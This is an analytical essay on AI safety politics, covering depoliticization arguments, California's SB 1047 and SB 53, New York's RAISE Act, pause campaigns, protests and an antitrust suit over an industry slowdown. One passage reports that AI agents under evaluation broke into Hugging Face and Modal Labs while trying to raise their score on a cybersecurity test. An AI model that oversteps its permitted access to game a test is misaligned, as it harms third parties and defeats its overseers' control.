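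The consensus-building camp would expect that once the parties take sides on AI, voters will judge a warning by the party of the person giving it. Evidence would then persuade fewer people, and bills would stall or pass on party-line votes. The camp would expect laws to pass more easily while experts agree and politicians have no fixed position.

The critical debate camp would expect an expert consensus to produce modest measures, such as standard tests, that leave the industry much as it was. On this view, some of the people left out of the consensus would come to dismiss the danger altogether, while an open dispute would put larger choices before legislators, such as whether to ban some systems or bring them under public ownership.

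Whether the dispute widened the range of choices is a better test than whether a bill failed. If a bill failed, consensus-builders could blame the fight, while their critics could say the bill offered people too little to fight for.

### Keeping AI safety out of party politics

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe have drawn the same lesson from climate change as the consensus-building camp. As early as 2020, Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* listed politicization among the things that could ruin discussion of extinction risk, along with false alarms, excessive secrecy and the subject's association with science fiction. The two AI researchers feared that arguments about AI's dangers would become tied to political ideologies, as beliefs about climate change had.

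Politicization could also damage the science. Critch and Krueger cited arguments that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist, and that political pressure can influence which problems scientists study. They wanted people to keep checking whether AI researchers felt free to say what they thought and whether the public agreed with the experts.

Critch and Krueger used "politicization" to mean something close to partisan polarization, so part of their disagreement with people who welcome public dispute is over the word's meaning.

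Gun control is an example of what they hoped to avoid. American officials long treated it mainly as a matter of crime and public safety. After activists changed the direction of the National Rifle Association in 1977, people's positions on gun control became a sign of their identity and party, and states passed increasingly extreme laws both for and against it. Even on this polarized issue, many Republicans and Democrats still support some restrictions, such as keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders.

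Writers on forums popular with AI safety supporters have proposed rules for keeping the cause from becoming partisan. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* separates "load-bearing" politics, such as licensing, treaties and controls on computing power, from "hobby" politics, such as opinions on immigration or housing. It advises the movement to drop the hobby politics, because each such opinion makes it less credible to people who don't already agree. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* recommends endorsing only bills with sponsors from both parties. It criticizes advocates who relied on President Biden's executive order, because the order didn't need any Republican's support.

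These rules are harder to apply than they look, because a campaigner would have to decide whether job losses or the ownership of AI companies are part of the mission or a distraction from it, which is itself a political choice. One reader who commented on *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* objected that plenty of people on the left also fear extinction, and that it made no sense to turn down their help in order to court a right that ignored AI's harms. *The current AI strategic landscape* raised concerns about a split between left and right and suggested ways to interest conservatives, but ruled out pretending to be one.

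A split over AI risk can also do harm without involving the political parties. *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes hostility between "accelerationists", who want faster AI development, and "safetyists". It argues that this hostility makes compromise impossible and leads each side to watch only what the other is doing.

### The argument for quiet lawmaking

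Some advice recommends avoiding attention as well as party labels. The general theory behind this advice comes from Slow Boring's *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress*, a 2021 newsletter essay about US lawmaking. It notes that in President Obama's last two years, a supposedly paralyzed Congress rewrote national school policy, overhauled the Department of Veterans Affairs and banned plastic microbeads from cosmetics. These laws passed with large majorities from both parties and little publicity.

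The essay argues that Congress could act because the public wasn't paying attention. When a bill is famous, its success helps the president, so members of the other party have a reason to block it even if they like what it does. Those who vote for it may also face a primary challenge. An obscure bill carries less of this risk. The essay therefore advises advocates to educate congressional staff and help interested members rather than run hashtag campaigns or build mass membership groups.

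The essay's examples do not prove that silence produces agreement. Congress may have passed the microbead ban quietly because few people objected to it. The essay also cites stronger evidence from the political scientist Frances Lee, who found that when a president champions an issue, the parties in Congress move further apart on it.

The policy writer Anton Leicht applied similar caution to AI in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, a September 2025 essay in the newsletter *Threading the Needle*. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Leicht thought the issue ill-suited to a broad coalition. According to the same article, striking Hollywood writers, neighbors protesting against a data center and researchers who study the far future of AI have little to unite them. But Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the field may only get what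 it wants by broadening its base.

Under Schattschneider's theory, the quiet approach has a practical weakness. Safety advocates cannot keep a dispute small by themselves, because a company that is losing a private negotiation can take its case to the public, and other groups may join uninvited. Quiet lawmaking is easiest on subjects where nobody has much reason to object publicly, but AI companies have a great deal of money at stake.

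### Opposite hopes

People who want AI safety kept out of party politics and critics of depoliticization can watch the same event and hope for opposite results.

| Event | Critics of depoliticization | People who want AI safety kept out of party politics |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and companies agree on standards before anyone drafts a bill | A loss, because the public had no say | A success, because the parties had nothing to fight over |
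| Unions, artists and investors join a dispute over a safety bill | A gain, especially if they bring new proposals | A risk, because new allies may tie the bill to one party |
| The two parties take opposite positions | A gain only if voters get a wider choice | The outcome they most want to avoid |
| Congress passes a modest law with little publicity | A doubtful gain, because elected members decided but few others took part | Close to the ideal |

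Pepermans and Maeseele's consensus-building camp takes a position between them. It wants agreement, but unlike the advocates of quiet lawmaking, it also wants the public to engage with the subject.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, warned publicly that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, the warning jolted lawmakers. The Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar was working on a safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. Sources told Gold that it was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that the talks were taking place behind the scenes, while OpenAI lobbied Congress publicly and privately.

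## California's SB 1047: who joined the fight and what it settled

The critique's first prediction is that few kinds of people take part in disputes over AI risk. If talk of catastrophe persuades people that only experts can help, unions, actors and ordinary businesses should have ignored California's Senate Bill 1047. The bill is a good test because it was about catastrophe and so many AI companies are based in the state. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both chambers of the legislature passed the final version by the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29.

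### What the bill required

The final text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered only very large models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million in computing power. The most advanced models of the time used roughly a tenth of that computing power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis written for a June hearing. A company that trained a covered model further, which engineers call fine-tuning, became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would only rise with inflation.

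Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of similar severity

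The model had to cause the harm or materially enable it. Information that an ordinary person could have found elsewhere did not count.

Before training a covered model, the bill required a developer to protect it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under the developer's control, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test the model and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted version and give the state's attorney general the full one on request. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test it and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year, and it had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Companies that rented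 out large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. The largest penalties applied when a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. A company that spent $100 million on that computing power could owe $10 million and then $30 million. It could also owe damages, and it could not use a contract to pass the liability on to its customers. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its protocol with those of its rivals, so even a weak protocol might have helped in court if it was no weaker than theirs.

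Employees could report dangers to the attorney general or the labor commissioner without losing their jobs, even if the company had broken no law and the model was too small for the bill to cover. The same protection extended to contractors and to unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

The last part of the bill would have set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster for research and for people who could not afford their own. The cluster would preferably have been at the University of California, and the plan depended on the legislature funding it.

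SB 1047 placed all its safety duties on companies that the state could identify. It even required developers to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's harmful actions back to that model. The bill was not about structural risk, although the threat of penalties would have changed companies' incentives in the way Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended. It is therefore a better test of critics' claims about catastrophe than of their claims about structural-risk language.

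### How legislators changed it

Wiener's first draft would have exempted developers from most of its duties if they made a "positive safety determination", as Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* explained. Developers had to reasonably believe that the model would not have hazardous abilities or come close to having them. The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, pointed out that they had to decide this before training the model, when they had nothing to test. The Assembly committee agreed that the rule was confusing and proposed removing the exemption. This made the bill stricter, because every developer of a covered model would have to assess its risks.

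Other changes made the bill milder. The June version created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, which would accredit auditors and charge fees. The final bill left the work to an existing agency and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The June version required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk. By August, the bill required them to take "reasonable care", which is closer to the ordinary standard in negligence cases and depends more on how the developer behaved than on how the model turned out. The June version also allowed the attorney general to ask a court to order the deletion of a model. The final text mentions injunctions and damages but not deletion.

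The deletion of the bill's pricing and access rules before the final vote matters more for the critique. The June version would have required companies selling access to a covered model to publish a uniform price list, and barred them from discriminating unlawfully or acting anticompetitively in deciding who got access and at what price. Operators of computing clusters faced the same rules. This was as close as the bill came to regulating economic power over AI.

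The board also fits the critics' picture of expert control. It had to include specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, two academics, someone from the AI industry and someone from the open-source community. The Senate Rules Committee would choose the other two members. The bill reserved no seat for workers or consumers. It did require the CalCompute consortium, which would plan a public computer, to draw on labor organizations and consumer advocates, but it gave them no role in deciding which models were dangerous.

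### Who took part

By the June hearing, 39 organizations had registered their support, 19 were opposed and four wanted changes first. The supporters were more varied than the critics would expect. At least a dozen were AI safety groups, such as Redwood Research and student societies at Harvard and MIT, and many others were small technology companies, but they also included the California council of the Service Employees International Union, the Latino Community Foundation and a branch of the progressive network Indivisible. Three outside groups had sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm, the youth organization Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic inequality.

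The opponents were an odder mixture. Most were technology trade associations, but the land title industry, fuel retailers and the Flasher Barricade Association, which represents suppliers of roadwork barriers, also opposed the bill. The Chamber had written on behalf of a coalition, and some of these groups probably joined out of a general dislike of new liability. Their opposition is weak evidence of their views on AI, but it does show how quickly a business lobby can bring in allies, as Schattschneider would have expected.

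The fight then spread well beyond Sacramento. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists prominent people and organizations on each side and concludes that the split did not follow traditional lines. Hollywood actors and unions supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, although he owned an AI company. Actors had their own dispute over AI copies of their faces and voices, so their support does not prove that they were worried about biological weapons.

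Democrats were most sharply divided in San Francisco. Wiener represented the city in the state senate, but Nancy Pelosi, who represented it in Congress, and London Breed, its mayor, both opposed his bill. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, also opposed it. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported that criticism from prominent Democrats had grown in the weeks before the veto.

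The AI industry was also divided. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic gave it qualified support. Among investors, Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures registered their support, but the much larger Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, researchers who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, backed the bill, as did the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that it would harm research. Some employees disagreed with their employers. The committee's analysis begins with an open letter in which current and former staff of AI companies warned that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

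Opposition in the legislature grew, in line with the publicity, even though the bill's text had become milder in several respects. According to CalChamber (2024), the state senate passed the bill by 32 to 1 in May, the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on August 28, and the senate approved the Assembly's amended version by 30 to 9 the next day. Another 15 Assembly members did not vote, which has much the same effect as voting no because a bill needs a majority of all the seats.

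These votes only roughly followed party lines. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) shows that when a senate committee considered the bill in May, its five Democrats voted yes and its two Republicans, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, did not vote. One of the five Democrats, Josh Becker, voted against the bill in August.

The first prediction fails in its simple form, since a union, actors, small firms and community groups all took part in a dispute about catastrophe. It is harder to say whether these newcomers affected the result. Complaints from businesses and open-source developers led to changes in the bill's text, and the governor later repeated one of the Chamber's main arguments. The wider coalition in favor may have helped the bill through the legislature, but it did not prevent the governor's veto. There is also little sign that ordinary voters took part, since nearly everyone who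 can be counted belonged to an organization or was already well known.

### What they argued about

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run and alter a copy. The Chamber argued that a company could not build a shutdown into such copies and should not be liable for what strangers did with them. The committee addressed the first complaint by limiting the shutdown rule to models the developer controlled. It told open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain an "immutable kill switch".

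The complaint about liability was stronger, as the committee's own figures show. OpenAI had reported that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Leaked specifications, which may not be accurate, suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Yet the original developer stayed responsible until someone else had retrained the model using nearly a third of the computing power set as the threshold for a new model. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much retraining. Changing the standard to "reasonable care" eased this problem, but a cautious company might still have decided not to publish its most capable models. Supporters could reply that this was the right decision for a model that might help to kill thousands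 of people.

Both sides claimed to speak for small firms. The National Federation of Independent Business opposed the bill, and the Chamber warned that it would affect startups. One reply was that a startup without $100 million to spend on computing power had no duties under the bill. At a hearing, Wiener rejected the charge that the bill would stifle innovation and said his district was the center of the AI industry, according to a CalMatters transcript. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the bill was more lenient toward models built on top of the largest ones than toward new models from independent companies, and would therefore strengthen the companies that were already ahead. Critics of AI-risk talk make nearly the same complaint. Supporters pointed to CalCompute as a way to help smaller developers catch up.

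Opponents could also say that the harm was speculative. The committee itself described the bill as dealing with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". It answered with an argument from the Center for New American Security, a think tank, that legislatures move more slowly than the technology, so a state that waited for concrete harm would almost certainly regulate too late. Wiener, quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, complained more bluntly of a history of "waiting for harms to happen, and then wringing our hands".

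The deepest disagreement was over whether the law should regulate models or uses. The Chamber wanted rules for high-risk applications, such as systems that make important decisions about people. A hospital's diagnostic tool and a poetry generator carry different risks, even if they run on the same model. Regulating uses works well when the danger comes from a known use, but less well when a criminal might find a use the developer never intended, because then there is no hospital or bank to regulate. In that case, the developer may be the only one who can test for the danger in advance.

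### The governor's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, sided with the Chamber on whether to regulate models or their uses. He objected that the bill made no distinction based on whether a company deployed a system in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. This objection is a little unfair, since most of the duties concerned training and releasing a model and did not apply again with each use.

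His other main objection was that the bill covered too few models. Smaller, specialized models could turn out to be just as dangerous, he wrote, so regulating only the most expensive ones might give the public a false sense of security. The committee had partly foreseen this problem, noting that the European Union had set a comparable threshold ten times lower, and it gave the state a way to change the computing threshold. But regulators could not change the $100 million minimum, so a dangerous model that was cheap to train would have stayed exempt until the legislature changed the law. Newsom was right about that gap, although closing it would have covered many of the smaller developers that opponents said they wanted to protect.

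Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and said that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. But he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and praised the work that experts were already doing for federal and state agencies. This is close to the critics' third step, in which a political choice becomes a job for specialists. Voters could also trace this choice to the elected governor who made it.

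Supporters thought Newsom had misdescribed a modest bill. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, said the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. Senator Wiener replied in a statement from his office that voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public" and that the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. The Chamber thanked the governor. Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of both houses, including 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received there.

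### From the experts to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had recruited leading figures in the field to advise the state, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. They included Li, who had opposed the bill, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the website California Compute. This is a strong example of what critics of depoliticization object to, because the governor handed professors a subject on which elected legislators had passed a law after months of open argument.

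Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025, before the experts had finished their work. Their final report, released in June, recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also favored checks by outside evaluators, but did not endorse any particular bill. Wiener then expanded SB 53 along similar lines, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It was the first American law aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

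SB 53 met less opposition. The state senate passed it 37 to 0 in May 2025, and a provisional count in the Assembly that September was 45 to 7, according to a floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025). Jones and Seyarto, the Republicans who had not voted on SB 1047 in committee, supported the new bill in May, as did Becker. But the unanimous vote came before the final report and concerned a narrower bill, so little of it can be credited to the experts. The Assembly vote is better evidence that opposition had eased, since 16 members had opposed SB 1047.

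Expert advice is only one explanation for the change. SB 53 also asked much less of the companies.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developers must write, publish and follow one | Large developers must do the same |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No such duty |
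| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent |
| Largest penalties | 10 percent of the cost of computing power, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| CalCompute | A consortium to plan it | A consortium to plan it |

The most important change from SB 1047 to SB 53 was the loss of the ban on release. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued in court that a company should never have released a model, even if the company had followed its own plan. Under SB 53, a company must describe how it handles catastrophic risk and follow that description, but it decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The public gets more information about that decision but little more power over it.

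The second bill also got less of a public hearing. Legislators amended it substantially on the Assembly floor and sent it back to committee on September 11, 2025. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), shows that the chair allowed two witnesses on each side, with two minutes apiece. Everyone else could give only their name, organization and position. Eight minutes of testimony is not much for a law of this kind, though the committee faced an end-of-session deadline and had heard an earlier version in July.

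New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar course. Its sponsors were state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, who, like Wiener, later ran for Congress. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, which meant removing the ban. The amended law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both governors accepted disclosure rules after the strongest restriction was removed, and both laws then faced federal attempts to override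 state regulation.

Asking experts for advice did lead to a law in California, but a weaker one than the legislature had already passed. Newsom's experts wrote a report and then returned the subject to elected politicians, whereas an independent central bank keeps its powers year after year. Politicians also kept returning to parts of SB 1047 that they had dropped. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which outline a system for independent audits of AI.

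### Scoring the episode on four measures

AI risk got more attention, at least among politicians and the industry. Newsom acknowledged in his veto message that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about AI's dangers. His remark is weaker evidence of how much the public noticed.

SB 1047 drew a broad range of participants for a technical bill, including a service workers' union and Hollywood as well as the AI labs, although well-organized groups did most of the campaigning. SB 53 then passed with fewer participants and a shorter final hearing.

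Division was high in 2024 and lower in 2025. Democrats disagreed among themselves, as did AI companies, so measuring only the distance between the parties would have missed most of the division.

SB 1047 widened the range of choices, but only to a point. It raised the question of whether a state could forbid the release of a model, and the largest AI companies, members of Congress and a governor all felt obliged to respond. It also proposed a publicly owned computing cluster, which survived into SB 53. But in a press release from his office, Senator Wiener presented the bill as a "light touch" measure that turned the companies' existing promises into law. The final text did not limit how fast companies could build more capable models, change who owned them or provide for workers they might replace.

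## Whether warnings and pause campaigns moved the public, or jobs and power bills did

The critique's second prediction, that the public would stay passive, was wrong in its simplest form. By the end of 2026, people had protested, signed petitions and demanded laws over AI. It is harder to tell whether they were moved by warnings of catastrophe or by worries about work, electricity bills and children.

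### The pause campaigns up to 2025

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. No leading lab paused, and Musk announced a new AI company that July.

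The letter raised the question of whether people should "automate away all the jobs" and stated that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." This wording is some evidence against the critics' view that talk of AI risk hides such choices. But signing a letter takes little effort, and the best-known signatories were researchers and executives.

Street campaigns started later and much smaller. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023 to campaign for an international treaty that would halt work on the most powerful systems. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a post by an organizer of the British branch, says the branch's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people when the year began. Over that year, the branch got 63 British politicians to sign an open letter and helped organize what the post calls the largest AI protest in the world.

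Stop AI, a San Francisco group, wanted companies to give up on smarter-than-human AI altogether. In July 2025, it announced a protest outside OpenAI's office under the headline "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" (Stop AI, 2025). That September, Guido Reichstadter, one of the group's founders, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office that lasted about a month. Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted for shorter periods outside Google DeepMind's office in London.

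In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, this one for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Hundreds of public figures signed at the start, and more than 100,000 people joined them within months. The signatories were an unusual political mix that included Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; Prince Harry; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

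### The Hugging Face break-in and the calls to slow down

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The evaluator METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training its models. He later told a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

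On July 28, employees of the leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, a much weaker request than a pause. Some signatories went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow down.

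In September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called for a ban on superintelligence after a string of AI-powered cyberattacks (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*). Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic five days later, and the two lawmakers unveiled their bill on September 23.

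The bill went much further than SB 1047. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and would pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The bill defines superintelligence as any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, so it may already have applied to models that companies were building. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

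The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

All this changed what employees, executives and legislators were willing to propose, but it is less clear that it brought large numbers of people out to protest. Stop the AI Race, a group for which Trazzi has acted as spokesperson, had already marched in San Francisco in March, from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI (Campbell 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). In September protesters gathered outside Dreamforce, a technology conference in the city (Torrez 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

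The most ambitious protest was a national walkout to "freeze" AI on October 20, organized by the nonprofit Irreplaceable. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions had launched Irreplaceable in August. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) described rallies across 50 US cities and college campuses, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) covered one of them. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) covered a PauseAI rally in November and a December march in London organized by Pull The Plug UK and the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

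| Date in 2026 | Protest | Reported size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 21 | March past three AI companies, San Francisco | Dozens | Campbell |
| September 17 | Rally at Dreamforce, San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
| October 20 | Walkout, outside OpenAI | About two dozen | KQED |
| October 20 | Walkout, State University of New York at Purchase | Dozens | News 12 |
| November 21 | PauseAI rally | About 1,000 | Mills |
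| December 5 | March to Downing Street, London | Hundreds | Mills |

The last two figures are rough and come from a short article on an AI news site. Even so, PauseAI's protests had grown a great deal from fewer than 50 people. All of these crowds were tiny by the standard Irreplaceable chose for itself. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* invokes the rally of June 12, 1982, when a million people filled Central Park in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons.

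Small protests may still have influenced the companies. On its page for a second San Francisco march, Stop The AI Race noted that Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause. This had been protesters' main request to Google DeepMind the previous September. The timing is suggestive, but Hassabis could have reached this view without the protests.

### What a demand to stop denies

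Even a small protest demanding a halt to AI development matters to Hay's theory, because it treats development as a choice and so takes it out of what he calls the realm of necessity. On the critics' account, warnings about an AI race should have had the opposite effect, making development seem inevitable.

Stop the AI Race is an especially good test of whether blaming competitive pressure makes people give up, because its protesters accept most of that explanation and still direct a demand at specific people. They want each chief executive to promise to pause if every other lab does too. They concede that a company that stops alone may lose its place to a rival, but they treat the problem as one that a handful of named people could solve by agreement. Amodei said at Davos that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones involved.

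Critics can fairly reply that nearly all of these campaigns speak for humanity rather than any particular group, a habit that Garibay-Petersen and colleagues had criticized in commentators. Bannon and Rice could sign the same statement in October 2025 because it took no position on who should own AI or who should pay for a halt. A pause could even benefit the leading companies, since they would keep their existing models while it held back their competitors. The 2025 statement did make public consent a condition of going ahead, which the 2023 statement on extinction had not, but it left open whether consent meant a vote, a law or a favorable opinion poll.

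The objection is weaker against the October walkout. Its organizers used warnings from AI researchers and executives as evidence against the companies, and printed them directly above complaints about stolen work, lost jobs and surveillance. One warning was an Anthropic employee's estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10 percent. "We will not give up our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives," the organizers wrote, in a sentence that also blamed "AI profit". Their 18 partner organizations included National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, the consumer group Public Citizen and Stop the AI Race.

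### Customers sue over a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to slow its advances for safety. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Six days later, four people who paid for the four companies' chatbots sued the companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide.

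The plaintiffs argued that customers get less for their money when rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than competition would require, and that antitrust law forbids such agreements. They traced the coordination to July, when senior lab employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs objected to private agreement as a "shortcut", but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for rules or an antitrust exemption.

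Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover some safety conversations. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who often criticizes technology companies, had said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under an exemption.

The suit complicates both sides of the theory. If antitrust law stops companies from agreeing to slow down, then legislators and judges partly maintain the race, and legislators could change that, which undercuts the claim that nobody chose it. But four executives settling the pace of a technology among themselves is close to what critics fear when they warn that the remedy will be coordination by leading firms. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, made that complaint when he said that AI "could kill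 us all" if powerful companies controlled safety through "private self-serving agreements". He used the fear of extinction to argue against corporate control, which is hard to reconcile with the critique.

### The case for jobs, bills and children

A simpler rival explanation is that people enter politics over things that affect them and that they can do something about. AI therefore became political when it threatened their work, electricity bills, neighborhoods and children. On this view, the risk campaigners were active at the same time, but other people built the movement.

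*AI Is Shaping Up to Be America's Next Political Fault Line* (Urwin, 2026) made most of this case in March, several months before the Hugging Face break-in. Urwin cited a survey in which 70 percent of participants expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created. The body that monitors the reliability of the North American grid had named new data centers as the main reason it expected electricity demand to rise over the next decade. Families had filed wrongful-death lawsuits accusing ChatGPT of acting as a "suicide coach" to teenagers. Urwin's list of what would matter to voters also included privacy and a possible investment bubble, but not extinction.

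Residents who dislike a planned data center, a warehouse of computers that AI runs on, can usually speak to the officials who will decide at a public meeting and vote against them later. They have no such meeting to attend before a company releases a model. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that meetings about data centers have had to move outdoors to fit the crowds, and contrasts a single small-town dispute with the largest AI safety protest in the world. The difference may reflect where people have a chance to intervene as much as what frightens them.

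Opinion changed fastest on local data centers. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) describes a national survey of 1,320 adult citizens between June 16 and July 19. Sixty-one percent opposed a data center near their home, 12 points more than four months earlier. Two broader measures did not change over that period: 39 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, and 68 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. If warnings about AI in general had caused the rise in opposition, these broader views should have changed too.

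Congress seemed to respond to the same pressure. In late September, when public warnings of catastrophe were at their height, the only action it could plausibly take before the election was a "relatively toothless" measure on consumers' electricity costs, according to News From The States' *Dumbfounds us all* (2026).

### Which came first

The timing differs for politicians and the public. California legislators were fighting over catastrophic risk in 2024, when they debated SB 1047, and local anger over data centers was not needed to start that fight. Concern about jobs and power bills therefore cannot explain the whole dispute.

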